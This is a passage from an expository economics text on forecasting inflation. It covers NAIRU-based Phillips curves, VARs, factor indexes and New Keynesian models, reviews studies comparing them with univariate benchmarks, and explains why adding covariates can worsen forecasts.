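Suppose inflation depends on one lag, with coefficient a, and each point of unemployment below the NAIRU adds 0.1 points to inflation every quarter. If unemployment stays one point below the NAIRU and a is 1, inflation keeps rising by 0.1 points every quarter. If a is 0.8, inflation levels off after rising by 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 points. A government could then keep unemployment lower permanently by accepting slightly higher inflation.

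In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that higher inflation cannot keep unemployment low permanently, because people come to expect the higher inflation and build it into wages and prices. The model is consistent with their argument if the coefficients on past inflation sum to one. Inflation is then steady at only one unemployment rate, the NAIRU. With a smaller sum, every unemployment rate is compatible with some steady rate of inflation.

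Early estimates of the sum of the coefficients on past inflation were well below one, and many economists read them as evidence of a permanent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Thomas Sargent pointed out that the sum reflects both how much inflation responds to expected inflation and how much expected inflation responds to past inflation. If people have good reason to expect a burst of inflation to fade, the sum will be below one even if no permanent trade-off exists. Gordon's estimates support this point, with a sum of 0.40 in 1892–1929, when inflation was much less persistent, 0.60 in 1929–53 and 1.06 in 1954–80.

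The restriction therefore suits periods when inflation behaves as if it had a unit root. Brayton and colleagues justify it this way for the postwar United States, where they found that the sum was almost always close to one when they estimated it without the restriction. By Sargent's reasoning, the sum should fall again if a central bank reliably brings inflation back to a target. A model that still imposes a sum of one would then overestimate how much of a temporary rise in inflation will last.

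### What a drifting NAIRU changes

If the NAIRU is fixed, a given unemployment rate always pushes inflation in the same direction. This assumption became a problem in the 1990s, when unemployment fell below earlier estimates of the NAIRU but inflation did not rise. The CPI equation of Brayton and colleagues fits best if the NAIRU dropped from 6.1 to 4.8 percent at the end of 1994.

Gordon now lets the NAIRU move a little each quarter:

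u*ₜ = u*ₜ₋₁ + random step

This is the same equation as for the trend in the UC-SV model, but Gordon limits the size of the steps. Without a limit, the estimated NAIRU would jump around to fit every error in the inflation equation. His estimates stay between 5.7 and 6.5 percent from 1962 to 1988, then fall to 5.3 percent in 1998 and 4.8 percent in 2004–06. If he leaves out the supply shocks, the estimate climbs above 8 percent in the mid-1970s, because the model can then account for high inflation only with a high NAIRU.

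A drifting NAIRU also changes how a forecaster interprets a weak response of inflation to low unemployment. Roberts, who kept the NAIRU fixed, concluded that the effect of unemployment on inflation had more than halved since the mid-1980s. Gordon, who let the NAIRU drift and included supply shocks, found no such decline. If unemployment is 5 percent and the unemployment term adds only 0.1 points to inflation, the NAIRU could be 6 percent with b at −0.1, or 5.25 percent with b at −0.4. If unemployment then rises to 8 percent, the term subtracts 0.2 points from the inflation forecast with the first pair of values and 1.1 points with the second.

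### Vector autoregressions

A vector autoregression, or VAR, forecasts inflation and its covariates together. It has one equation for each variable, and every equation uses recent values of all the variables. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, use the example of inflation, output growth g and a short-term interest rate r. With one lag, the inflation equation is

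πₜ₊₁ = c + a₁πₜ + a₂gₜ + a₃rₜ + error

The other two equations have the same form but different coefficients. Together, the three equations predict all three variables for the next quarter, and the forecaster puts the results back into the equations to predict the quarter after that. The forecaster doesn't have to decide in advance which variables affect which.

A VAR with p variables and L lags has p²L lag coefficients and p constants, so the total grows quickly as variables are added. With four lags, a three-variable model has 39 coefficients, including constants, and a ten-variable model has 410. Each equation of the ten-variable model has 41 coefficients, but Stock and Watson's ten-year rolling samples contain only 40 quarters, too few for ordinary regression to produce a unique set of estimates.

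Bayesian shrinkage makes large VARs usable by pulling each coefficient towards a starting value that the forecaster chooses. For a single coefficient,

final estimate = k × regression estimate + (1 − k) × starting value

k = m² / (m² + e²)

where e is the standard error of the regression estimate and m measures how far from the starting value the forecaster thinks the true coefficient might be. Suppose the starting value is 0, m is 0.1 and the regression estimate is 0.6. If e is 0.3, then k is 0.1 and the final estimate is only 0.06. If the data are more informative and e is 0.05, then k is 0.8 and the final estimate is 0.48.

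The most common starting values, known as the Minnesota prior, are 1 for the coefficient on a variable's own latest value and 0 for all other coefficients. Forecasters usually shrink the coefficients on other variables and on distant lags more strongly. With enough shrinkage, the VAR becomes a univariate model whose inflation forecast is the latest rate of inflation. Chen and Wang also describe the LASSO, a method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and works best when only a few variables matter.

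### One index from 85 indicators

Phillips curve forecasters can measure economic activity in dozens of ways, such as factory output, housing starts or new orders. A regression with four lags of 85 indicators would need 340 coefficients for the indicators alone. A factor model avoids this by treating all of them as noisy measures of one or a few common factors. With one factor F,

indicator i in month t = λᵢFₜ + noise

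where λᵢ is the strength of the link between the indicator and the factor.

The best-known example is the Chicago Fed National Activity Index (CFNAI), which follows a method that Stock and Watson developed in 1999 for forecasting inflation. According to the Chicago Fed (2026), it combines 85 monthly series: 23 on production and income, 24 on employment and hours, 15 on consumption and housing, and 23 on sales, orders and inventories. Economists at the bank convert series such as employment into growth rates, then rescale every series to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The index is the first principal component of the rescaled series, which is the weighted average that explains as much of their combined variation as possible.

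A reading of zero means the economy is growing at its average rate. In the Chicago Fed's January 2026 release, the index stood at −0.04 for November 2025, with 40 indicators contributing positively and 45 negatively. The same release revised October's reading from −0.21 to −0.42. Revisions occur partly because the bank uses projections for about a third of the series, which are not yet available when the index first comes out.

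Forecasters replace unemployment with the index in a Phillips curve to forecast inflation. With four lags, they then estimate four coefficients on the index instead of 340 on the separate indicators. But the index's weights depend only on how the indicators move together, so it may leave out movements that matter for inflation.

In *Latent Variable Phillips Curve*, Bargman, Medda and Sharma (2026) instead choose the weights to predict inflation. Their method gives each covariate one weight and each lag one coefficient, and multiplies the two. With three covariates and eight lags, it needs 12 coefficients including a constant, compared with 25 if each covariate had a separate coefficient at every lag. It needs fewer because it assumes that all the covariates affect inflation with the same delays.

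### The New Keynesian Phillips curve

The New Keynesian Phillips curve replaces past inflation with expected future inflation:

πₜ = a × inflation expected next quarter + b(uₜ − u*) + error

where a is close to 1. A common derivation, based on work by Guillermo Calvo in 1983, assumes that firms can change their prices only at random intervals. A firm that gets the chance sets the average of the prices it expects to want until its next chance, so its price depends on the conditions it foresees.

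Next quarter's inflation depends in the same way on the quarter after, and so on. If a is 1, current inflation therefore differs from its expected long-run level by b times the sum of the current unemployment gap and all expected future gaps. Suppose everyone learns that unemployment will be one point above the NAIRU for four quarters and then return to it. With b at −0.1, inflation changes as follows, in percentage points:

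| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with past inflation | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Model with expected inflation | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Inflation falls slowly and stays lower when the equation includes past inflation, but drops at once and then recovers when it includes expected inflation instead. To use the version with expected inflation, a forecaster would need to know what firms expect.

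Economists often estimate the expected inflation in the New Keynesian equation by regressing inflation on its recent values and unemployment. Substituting that estimate into the equation makes inflation a function of past inflation and unemployment, as in an ordinary Phillips curve. Gordon treats Roberts's equation as an example of this. The theory adds no information by itself, though a survey of expected inflation would.

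Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler proposed a hybrid equation with both past and expected inflation, and reported that expected inflation mattered much more. Jeremy Rudd and Karl Whelan objected that Galí and Gertler estimated expectations using variables, such as commodity prices, that they left out of the inflation equation. If commodity prices affect inflation directly, this method will count that effect as an effect of expectations. Gordon agrees and calls the New Keynesian curve an empirical failure for the United States, though he was defending his own rival model. He accepts that models with forward-looking expectations are needed to explain how some countries ended very high inflation quickly.

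Few researchers have tested New Keynesian forecasts. Stock and Watson describe one study, by Fabio Canova, in which these forecasts were never the best and generally did poorly for the United States between 1996 and 2000. Other Phillips curve forecasts also did badly in those years.

### Forecasting the covariates

Suppose next quarter's inflation equals this quarter's minus 0.1 times this quarter's unemployment gap. If inflation is 3 percent now and the gap is 2 points, the forecast for next quarter is 2.8 percent. The forecast for the next four quarters also depends on how unemployment changes. Inflation will average 2.8 percent if the gap closes next quarter, 2.5 percent if it stays at 2 points, and 2.2 percent if it rises to 4 points next quarter and stays there.

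The triangle model needs forecasts of its predictors even to forecast inflation one quarter ahead, because it uses unemployment and food and energy prices from the same quarter as the inflation it predicts. Stock and Watson forecast unemployment, relative food and energy prices, and relative import prices with separate eight-lag AR models. Their multivariate inflation forecast therefore relies on univariate forecasts, which cannot predict a new oil shock.

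A direct forecast does not need forecasts of the covariates. A VAR forecasts them along with inflation, which requires more coefficients. The table shows the number of coefficients in each design, including constants.

| Model | In the inflation equation | Elsewhere in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Atkeson–Ohanian | 0 | 0 |
| IMA(1,1) | 1 | 0 |
| AR with one to six lags | 2 to 7 | 0 |
| Direct Phillips curve, four lags each of inflation and unemployment | 9 | 0 |
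| Roberts's equation, with an eight-lag AR model for unemployment | 5 | 9 |
| Triangle model, Stock and Watson's version | 22 | 27 |
| VAR, three variables and four lags | 13 | 26 |
| VAR, ten variables and four lags | 41 | 369 |
| Direct factor model, four lags each of inflation and the CFNAI | 9 | 85 index weights |

Stock and Watson's triangle model has a fixed NAIRU and no productivity term. Its 24 lags of inflation count as only five coefficients, because the lags in each of six groups share a coefficient, and the sixth is determined by the requirement that the lag coefficients sum to one. The UC-SV model does not fit in the table, because its trend and variances change every quarter.

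Gordon tested the triangle model by estimating it on data up to 1997 and then simulating inflation for 1998–2007, with an RMSE of 0.70 points. The simulation fed its own simulated inflation back in as lags, but it used the actual unemployment, food, energy and import price figures for those ten years rather than forecasts. As Gordon acknowledges, the exercise tests whether his variables help to explain inflation, not whether a forecaster in 1997 could have predicted it.

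## Which kind has been more accurate on average?

In most tests without the hindsight built into Gordon's simulation, Phillips curves forecast American inflation after the mid-1980s no better than a good univariate model did, and often worse. Their errors ranged from almost the same size as the univariate model's to three times as large. The gap depends on the measure of activity, the price index, the years and, above all, the univariate model used as the benchmark.

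### Atkeson and Ohanian's test

During the 1990s the usual benchmark was an AR model, and the Phillips curve's lead over it was shrinking. In a 1994 working paper that Stock and Watson describe, Ted Jaditz and Chera Sayers forecast CPI inflation one month ahead for 1986–1991. Their VAR, which added industrial production, producer prices and a short-term interest rate, beat a one-lag AR model by only 1.5 percent. In Stock and Watson's own 1999 study, the RMSE of a Phillips curve with unemployment was 0.89 times that of an AR model in 1970–1983 but 1.01 times in 1984–1996. An index of 85 activity indicators, the forerunner of the CFNAI, still beat the AR model in both periods, so it seemed that the Phillips curve might only need a better measure of activity.

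Atkeson and Ohanian used a naive forecast, last year's inflation rate, as the benchmark in place of an AR model. They compared it with three types of Phillips curve over 1984–1999 (Clement 2001, *The Magic's Gone*). The simplest, in which the change in inflation depends only on unemployment, had errors 88 percent larger than the naive forecast's. A version with past values of inflation and unemployment was about as accurate as the naive forecast, and a version with the index of 85 indicators had errors at least 4 percent larger than the naive forecast's.

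Atkeson and Ohanian tried 264 Phillips curve specifications, combining three price indexes, two measures of activity and many choices of lags. Stock and Watson report that the specifications' RMSEs relative to the naive forecast ran from 0.99 to 1.94. Compared with the naive forecast, a forecaster who happened to pick the best specification in 1984 would have reduced the errors by 1 percent, while one who picked the worst would have nearly doubled them. Atkeson and Ohanian also found that the Phillips curves predicted whether inflation would rise or fall no better than a coin toss.

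They also tested the Greenbook forecasts, which the Federal Reserve Board's staff prepare for the committee that sets interest rates. The staff use Phillips curve models but add their own judgement. The test had to stop in 1996 because the Board releases Greenbooks only after several years. Stock and Watson write that the staff did worse than the naive forecast, but Clement reports an error ratio of 1.01, which is practically a tie. Even that is striking, because the staff had far more information than last year's inflation rate, which is all the naive forecast uses.

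Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should give up looking for a better Phillips curve forecasting model. Their 16 years of data for one country and one forecast horizon are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### Other years, and too few of them

Stock and Watson describe several studies that checked whether the result held in other periods. In 2002, Jonas Fisher, C. T. Liu and R. Zhou re-estimated Phillips curves on rolling 15-year samples. Their models beat the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast in 1977–1984 and, for PCE inflation, in 1993–2000 as well. In 2004, Fisher and Scott Brave tried more predictors and averages of several forecasts. Some of the resulting forecasts beat the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast in 1993–2000, but not in 1985–1992.

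Fisher, Liu and Zhou also disputed the comparison with a coin toss. Their Phillips curves with the CFNAI correctly predicted whether inflation would rise or fall 60 to 70 percent of the time. The naive forecast always predicts no change, so it gives no direction. A model can do well on direction and still have a larger RMSE than the naive forecast. If it predicts a fall of 1 point and inflation falls by 0.2, its error is 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 for the naive forecast. A central bank deciding whether to raise or cut interest rates might still want to know the direction.

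Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden made the test harder by using real-time estimates of the output gap. Phillips curves with these estimates beat an AR model before 1983 but not in 1984–2002. In 2006, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken, who also used real-time output gaps, examined whether such a deterioration could be due to chance. They used a bootstrap, which simulates many artificial histories, to see how much relative RMSEs vary by chance alone. They concluded that much of the poor performance could have occurred even if the Phillips curve had never changed, although they found some evidence that the coefficients on the output gap had shifted.

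There are only 14 separate year-ahead forecasts between 1990 and 2003, so luck can have a large effect on the models' relative accuracy. Suppose two models are equally accurate in the long run, and their errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 because the same shocks affect both forecasts. Over 14 independent forecasts, the ratio of their RMSEs will fall roughly between 0.77 and 1.30 nine times in ten. A relative RMSE of 1.2 over such a period is therefore weak evidence against a Phillips curve, and 0.8 is weak evidence for one. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for ratios close to 2.

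### Phillips curves with ten sets of covariates

Ang and colleagues tested ten Phillips curves and fifteen models that use interest rates. They forecast four price indexes a year ahead: the headline CPI, the CPI without shelter, the core CPI and the PCE deflator. One test period began at the end of 1985 and the other at the end of 1995, and both ran to 2002 for most models. Their benchmark was an ARMA(1,1) model:

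πₜ₊₁ = μ + φπₜ + ψeₜ + eₜ₊₁

Here e is the quarter's surprise. When φ is 1 and μ is 0, this is the IMA(1,1) model, with ψ equal to −θ. When φ is below 1, inflation gradually returns to an average level.

The Phillips curves beat the ARMA model in nine of 80 comparisons (ten curves, four indexes and two periods), and five of those nine were for core CPI. The interest-rate models won only eight of their 120 comparisons. The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast beat the ARMA model in five of eight comparisons and the Phillips curves in 72 of 80.

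The table gives relative RMSEs for the longer period, with the ARMA model as the benchmark.

| Model | Headline CPI | Core CPI | PCE deflator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atkeson–Ohanian | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Phillips curve with GDP growth | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Phillips curve with labour's share of income | 1.08 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| Phillips curve with output gap from a curved trend | 1.47 | 2.46 | 1.70 |

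GDP growth did best, with five of the nine wins, although Ang and colleagues note that recent Phillips curve research had hardly used it. The output gap in the last row is the difference between GDP and a quadratic trend that they re-estimated every quarter. After 1995, its relative RMSE for core CPI reached 3.26. Much of the poor performance thus came from this one way of measuring the gap, and a forecaster who used GDP growth or unemployment instead would have made much smaller errors.

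For core CPI after 1995, whether the multivariate model was more accurate depends on the univariate benchmark. The Phillips curve with GDP growth had an RMSE of about 0.50 points, more than 17 percent below the ARMA model's 0.60. But the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast, which uses only past inflation, had an RMSE of 0.37.

Ang and colleagues also checked whether a Phillips curve could improve on the ARMA forecast when the two were combined. They estimated the weights in

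inflation = λ × ARMA forecast + (1 − λ) × Phillips curve forecast + error

If the Phillips curve's weight, 1 − λ, is zero, the curve adds nothing. For core CPI after 1995, the estimated weight for the model with GDP growth was 1.18. Its standard error is 0.12 under a method that allows for the overlap between successive forecasts, which makes the weight look clearly positive. Under a second method, which also allows for uncertainty about the models' coefficients, the standard error is 1.38, so the true weight could easily be zero. By the second method, none of the 80 Phillips curves made a statistically significant positive contribution, but with standard errors this large, the test could easily have missed a useful one.

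Ang and colleagues also tried averaging forecasts from several models, which generally did not help.

### A contest with 192 procedures

Studies that use different price indexes, years and benchmarks are hard to compare. Stock and Watson therefore tested 157 models and 35 ways of combining them on the same American data from 1953 to early 2008. They forecast five inflation measures a year ahead and compared each procedure with the UC-SV model in up to six periods. Most of their 15 covariates measure economic activity, including GDP, employment, factory capacity in use and housing permits. They left out surveys because they wanted to improve forecasting models, "not to delegate this work to others".

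The UC-SV model forecast headline CPI inflation more accurately in both 1993–2000 and 2001–2007 than the average of Phillips curve forecasts that each used a single activity measure. In the first period, its RMSE was 0.68 points, compared with about 0.75 points for the averaged forecast (a relative RMSE of 1.11). In the second, when energy prices made CPI inflation more volatile, the RMSEs were 1.05 and about 1.37 points (a relative RMSE of 1.30).

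Averaging helped, because most of the separate forecasts were worse. Growth in housing permits was the only activity measure that beat the UC-SV model in 1993–2000, with a relative RMSE of 0.97 when Stock and Watson estimated its Phillips curve on all past data. The same Phillips curve had a relative RMSE of about 1.67 in 2001–2007. In those later years, every Phillips curve with a single activity measure had a relative RMSE of at least 1.22, regardless of the estimation sample or the rule for choosing lags. Models with other covariates, such as wages, exchange rates and interest rates, did no better on average.

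Core CPI inflation was steadier, so an error could be large relative to the UC-SV model's but small in percentage points. In 1993–2000, the UC-SV model's RMSE was 0.31 points. A Phillips curve that used the level of unemployment and all past data had a relative RMSE of 1.92, or about 0.60 points. The extra 0.3 points matters to a central bank with a 2 percent goal, but it is much less alarming than the ratio alone. The model with GDP growth was nearly as accurate as the UC-SV model in those years, with a relative RMSE of 1.02, and more accurate in 2001–2007, at 0.92.

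Stock and Watson also found that Phillips curves tended to forecast well or poorly at the same times. When the model using unemployment forecast well, models using many other activity measures did reasonably well too. Which measure forecasters chose therefore mattered less than whether they used one at all. Before 1993, using one improved forecasts more often. In 1985–1992, the averaged activity forecast of CPI inflation had a relative RMSE of 0.96, slightly better than the UC-SV model.

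These figures partly conflict with Brave and Fisher's. The Atkeson–Ohanian forecast had a relative RMSE of 1.00 in 1985–1992 and 1.10 in 1993–2000. Stock and Watson's averaged activity forecast was more accurate than it in the first period and equally accurate in the second, whereas Brave and Fisher found gains only in the second. Both studies split the years at the same point, so the difference must come from the inflation measures, covariates and estimation methods.

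### How the benchmark decides the verdict

In the same CPI contest, the AR model's relative RMSE was 1.03 in 1993–2000 and 1.39 in 2001–2007. The averaged activity forecast's 1.30 therefore looks good beside it:

1.30 / 1.39 = 0.94

A researcher who used only the AR model as a benchmark would have reported that activity measures cut forecast errors by 6 percent in 2001–2007. The same forecasts had errors 30 percent larger than the UC-SV model's. The table gives the same comparison for other benchmarks and for the triangle model with a fixed NAIRU.

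| Benchmark | Averaged activity forecast, 1993–2000 | Averaged activity forecast, 2001–2007 | Triangle model, 1993–2000 | Triangle model, 2001–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UC-SV | 1.11 | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Rolling IMA(1,1) | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Atkeson–Ohanian | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| AR | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.80 |

The AR model seems to have done badly after 2000 because it put too much weight on the latest inflation figures. An IMA(1,1) with θ fixed at 0.25, which puts heavy weight on each surprise, did even worse, with an RMSE 1.52 times that of the UC-SV model. With θ at 0.65, the ratio was 1.12. A multivariate model can beat such an AR model just by responding less to temporary movements in inflation, even if its covariates contain little information about inflation.

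The UC-SV model may be too demanding a benchmark, because γ was chosen with the benefit of hindsight. The rolling IMA(1,1), which did not have that benefit, still beat the averaged activity forecast in both periods. It lost to the triangle model by 2 percent in 2001–2007, but a gap that small over seven years could easily be luck. The triangle model's lead depended on Gordon's supply shock terms, without which its errors were 34 percent larger than the UC-SV model's in both periods.

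The choice of benchmark also makes published results harder to combine. In 2006 Sandra Eickmeier and Christina Ziegler collected 46 studies of factor models, with 19,819 relative RMSEs for inflation in the United States and elsewhere. They found that factor models generally beat univariate benchmarks at every horizon. Stock and Watson object that the studies used different benchmarks, so an average of their relative RMSEs has no clear meaning.

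Some favourable results do not depend on a weak benchmark. William Gavin and Kevin Kliesen found in 2008 that factor forecasts beat both a twelve-lag AR model and the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast over 1983–2007, with relative RMSEs between 0.88 and 0.95. They used monthly data and a longer period than Atkeson and Ohanian. Their AR model also beat the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast for three of four inflation measures. Most studies with quarterly data found the reverse, and Stock and Watson could only guess at the reason for the difference.

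Faust and Wright (2013) later compared a large set of older and newer methods in *Forecasting Inflation*. Judgemental survey forecasts beat the models, often by a wide margin. According to the summary of the results by Nason and Palasciano (2025) in *Forecasting UK Consumer Price Inflation with RaGNAR*, the most effective of the remaining methods tended to be simple ones with few or no parameters.

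These American studies mostly cover the same years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among studies of different periods would be. Anything unusual about the late 1990s affected the results of Atkeson and Ohanian, Ang and colleagues, and Stock and Watson. Evidence from other countries is therefore especially useful.

### Other rich countries

In a 2007 study that Stock and Watson describe, Fabio Canova forecast inflation in the G7 countries four and eight quarters ahead for 1996–2000, using unemployment, employment, output gaps, GDP growth, money growth and interest rates. For the United States, neither regressions with one covariate nor VARs with three variables beat the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast, though averages of several forecasts did slightly better. Multivariate models brought no consistent improvement in the other six countries either, and covariates that worked at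 one time often failed at another. This evidence is limited, because five years of forecasts contain very few separate observations for any one country, and inflation in different countries often responds to the same world events.

The euro area gives a longer and somewhat more favourable test. Bańbura and Bobeica (2020), in *Does the Phillips curve help to forecast euro area inflation?*, forecast consumer price inflation without energy one year ahead from 1994 to 2018. Their benchmarks were the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast and the UC-SV model, which performed almost equally well. In their basic Phillips curve, inflation returns to a fixed average and also responds to an output gap or unemployment gap:

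inflation next quarter − average = α × (inflation now − average) + β × gap next quarter + error

They forecast the gap with a four-lag AR model and re-estimated the equation on the latest 15 years of data.

This basic model was less accurate than the univariate benchmarks before the launch of the euro in 1999, before the financial crisis of 2008, and after the euro area's sovereign debt crisis. The difference was statistically significant only in the first period. In the 1990s inflation was falling across much of the future euro area, but the model kept predicting a return to the higher average of earlier years. After the debt crisis it again predicted too much inflation, especially when it used the unemployment gap.

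Bańbura and Bobeica then replaced the fixed average with a moving trend, which improved the forecasts considerably in some periods. One version of the trend is an exponentially weighted average of past inflation, like the forecast from an IMA(1,1) with θ = 0.95. With such changes, some Phillips curves were modestly more accurate than the UC-SV model most of the time. Results with real-time data for 2005–2018 were similar.

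A trend of this kind uses only past inflation, so forecasting better than the UC-SV model does not prove that the output gap helped. A cleaner test compares the model with a version that sets β to zero and is otherwise identical. Bańbura and Bobeica ran this test on the average of 36 variants of their basic model, which differ in their equations, lags and estimation samples. Including the output gap made the forecasts modestly more accurate for most of the period. The unemployment gap helped less consistently and made them less accurate towards the end.

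Bańbura and Bobeica forecast inflation without energy prices, which may partly explain why the output gap did better in their study than in many American tests. They left out energy prices, which depend heavily on world oil markets, because these respond less to domestic activity. Ang and colleagues likewise found that, for the United States, most of the cases in which Phillips curves beat the ARMA model were forecasts of core CPI.

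### Emerging economies

Duncan and Martínez-García (2018), in *New Perspectives on Forecasting Inflation in Emerging Market Economies*, found that the Atkeson–Ohanian forecast, a simple average of the last four quarters, was generally more accurate in emerging economies too. They used data from 1980 to 2016 for 14 countries and forecast between one and twelve quarters ahead. The simple average generally had a lower RMSE and predicted the direction of change better than its competitors, which included models with domestic covariates and Phillips curves that allow for foreign influences. A covariate that gave early warning of large movements would be especially valuable in emerging economies, because their inflation has often been higher and more volatile.

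In Pakistan, by contrast, two single-equation models that combined past inflation with other economic variables were more accurate than the best of three univariate benchmarks. Hanif and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating Performance of Inflation Forecasting Models of Pakistan*, compared forecasts 3 to 24 months ahead, using monthly data from July 1992 to June 2014. The best benchmark was a random walk, which predicts that the latest rate will continue. One of the two models that beat it used the output gap, oil prices, bank lending rates and money growth, and the other used world commodity prices, industrial production, money growth and the exchange rate.

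In Hanif and Malik's study, the ranking of methods changed with the level of inflation. When inflation was high, a single equation with covariates gave the best forecast at every horizon up to two years. When it was moderate, averages of several models' forecasts did best. When it was low, an average that excluded the highest forecasts was most accurate at short horizons, and a single equation was most accurate at longer ones. Hanif and Malik divided the years into these three groups using a statistical test on the data, so a forecaster at the time would not have known exactly where the boundaries lay. The study also covers only one country, and its best equations include oil or commodity prices as well as economic activity.

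### A recent win for other prices

Nason and Palasciano forecast British CPI inflation up to a year ahead from 114 monthly series, which are the CPI and the prices of its components. In their model, each series depends on its own past and the past of a few linked series. They generate the links at random, with a 3 percent chance for each pair, so a series has between three and four links on average. Each month they keep the sets of links that have given the best forecasts so far and average the forecasts from several of them.

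This method beat the standard univariate benchmarks at every horizon, and by the most at longer ones. It also beat the Bank of England's published forecasts four to six months ahead. Keeping the number of links small was important, because averaging many component prices gave a result that looked much like the overall CPI and added little to it.

The model is multivariate because it uses component prices as covariates, but it does not include an unemployment rate or output gap. Its success is therefore evidence that a single inflation series leaves out useful information about other prices, but not that Phillips curve forecasts have become more accurate again.

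## Why can adding a relevant variable make the forecast worse?

If forecasters knew exactly how each variable was related to future inflation, adding one could never make their forecasts worse on average, because they would give a useless variable a coefficient of zero. In practice they have to estimate the coefficients, often from data that later turn out to be wrong, and the relation may have changed by the time they use it. Central banks also respond to the same information, and their response can remove the relation.

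### The cost of estimating coefficients

Take a single covariate x, measured from its average. A regression on T observations estimates its coefficient with a variance of σ²/(T × variance of x), where σ² is the variance of the part of inflation that the model cannot explain. The forecast multiplies the estimated coefficient by x, so on average the estimation error adds

variance of x × σ² / (T × variance of x) = σ²/T

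to the expected squared error. With k covariates, the addition is about σ²k/T.

Four useless covariates estimated on 40 quarters therefore raise the expected squared error by 4/40, or 10 percent, and the RMSE by about 5 percent. Useful covariates also reduce σ². If they would remove a share R of the univariate model's squared error with known coefficients, adding them helps only if

(1 − R)(1 + k/T) < 1, which means R > k/(T + k)

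For four covariates, the break-even share is 9.1 percent (4/44) with 40 quarters of data and 3.0 percent with 128. If the true share is 5 percent, the covariates are relevant, but including them raises the expected squared error by 4.5 percent in the shorter sample and lowers it by 2 percent in the longer one.

The formula assumes independent regression errors, but year-ahead errors in successive quarters overlap, and 40 quarters contain only ten separate years. For a slow-moving variable such as unemployment, the estimation error can approach what it would be with only ten observations. The break-even share would then be 4/14, or 29 percent.

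Forecasters must also choose how many lags to use. Orphanides and van Norden (2004), in *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, forecast CPI inflation a year ahead for 1969–2002 with an AR model and with twelve models that each added a different estimate of the output gap. They first used one lag of each variable, a choice they made with hindsight, and then used a statistical criterion to choose the lags again every quarter. The switch raised the mean squared error of the output gap models by an average of 16 percent, but most of that increase also occurred in the univariate AR model, whose error rose by 13 percent.

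Estimation error is too small to explain the worst results. In Stock and Watson's comparison, the Phillips curve with unemployment had an RMSE 92 percent larger than the UC-SV model's for core CPI in 1993–2000. Some of that difference comes from how the two models treat past inflation. But the Phillips curve was estimated on more than 130 quarters of data, so even after allowing for the overlap, its four unemployment coefficients should have added only about 6 percent to the RMSE. Estimation error also doesn't explain the timing. The squared error it adds is proportional to σ², so it raises the RMSE by the same percentage in calm and turbulent periods, yet multivariate models often won before the mid-1980s. Shrinking the coefficients can also reduce estimation error, which matters most for models with many variables.

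### When the central bank acts on the forecast

Suppose next quarter's inflation depends on the central bank's target π*, this quarter's output gap x, a shock s that the bank can foresee, and noise e that nobody can foresee:

πₜ₊₁ = π* + κxₜ + sₜ + eₜ₊₁

Here κ is the effect of the output gap on inflation. If the bank can control the gap, it can cancel the foreseeable shock by setting

xₜ = −sₜ/κ

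Substituting this into the first equation gives

πₜ₊₁ = π* + eₜ₊₁

The output gap no longer appears in the equation for inflation. Because the noise is unpredictable, it is uncorrelated with the gap, and so is later inflation. Suppose κ is 0.5, the inflation target is 2 percent and the bank foresees a shock of 1 point. It holds output 2 percent below potential, which lowers inflation by 1 point, so inflation is 2 percent plus noise. When the bank foresees a shock of −1 point, it lets output rise 2 percent above potential, and inflation is again 2 percent plus noise. A forecaster who regressed inflation on the gap would estimate a coefficient of zero, although the gap's true effect is 0.5.

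Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro developed this argument in 2019. It implies that a failed Phillips curve forecast is weak evidence against the Phillips curve as a theory of what causes inflation. In this example, an investor who only wants to predict inflation can ignore the output gap and forecast 2 percent. But if the bank also ignored the gap and left output at potential, a 1-point shock would raise inflation to 3 percent, and the 2 percent forecast would be wrong.

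A central bank that offsets only part of each shock can even reverse the sign of the relation between output and inflation. If it offsets 80 percent of a 1-point shock, output is 1.6 percent below potential and inflation is 0.2 points above target. Low output then goes with high inflation, and the estimated coefficient on the output gap is 0.2/−1.6, or −0.125.

The Federal Reserve's staff reasoned in a similar way. Meade and Thornton (2010), in *The Phillips Curve and US Monetary Policy*, searched the transcripts of 176 policy meetings from 1982 to 2003 for terms such as "gap" and "NAIRU". At a meeting in September 1988, the staff economist Michael Prell said that growth would have to stay below potential for a while to relieve inflationary pressure. But policymakers disagreed about how useful such gaps were, and they made fewer than 30 percent of their remarks containing these terms while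 debating what policy to adopt. The argument requires the bank to resist inflation it can foresee, whatever model it uses, so this is not strong evidence against it.

Comparing forecast horizons provides another test. Monetary policy takes time to affect inflation, so the bank should be able to cancel more of a shock at longer horizons, which should make the output gap less useful. In an earlier version of their study with the same title, Orphanides and van Norden (2003) found a slight tendency in the other direction. They tested 14 models, the 12 output gap models and two that used output growth. Nine of the 14 beat the AR model three quarters ahead, and 12 beat it nine quarters ahead. Most of these gains were not statistically significant.

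The wrong sign on some covariates is also hard to explain by policy. Cecchetti, Chu and Steindel (2000), in *The Unreliability of Inflation Indicators*, found that when the price of oil rose by one dollar, inflation was 0.22 percentage points lower after four quarters. They thought a policy response was unlikely to have caused this. In the equations above, a foreseeable oil shock lowers later inflation only if the bank more than offsets it. A more likely reason is that their data start in 1975, and oil was especially expensive around 1980, just before inflation fell sharply.

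Even if policy completely offsets the gap's effect on inflation, the gap only becomes useless as a predictor. A model estimated under such a policy would give it a coefficient near zero and forecast only slightly worse than a univariate model. Adding a covariate makes forecasts much worse only if the forecaster uses a coefficient that no longer applies or a wrong value for the covariate.

### Output gaps that later data revise

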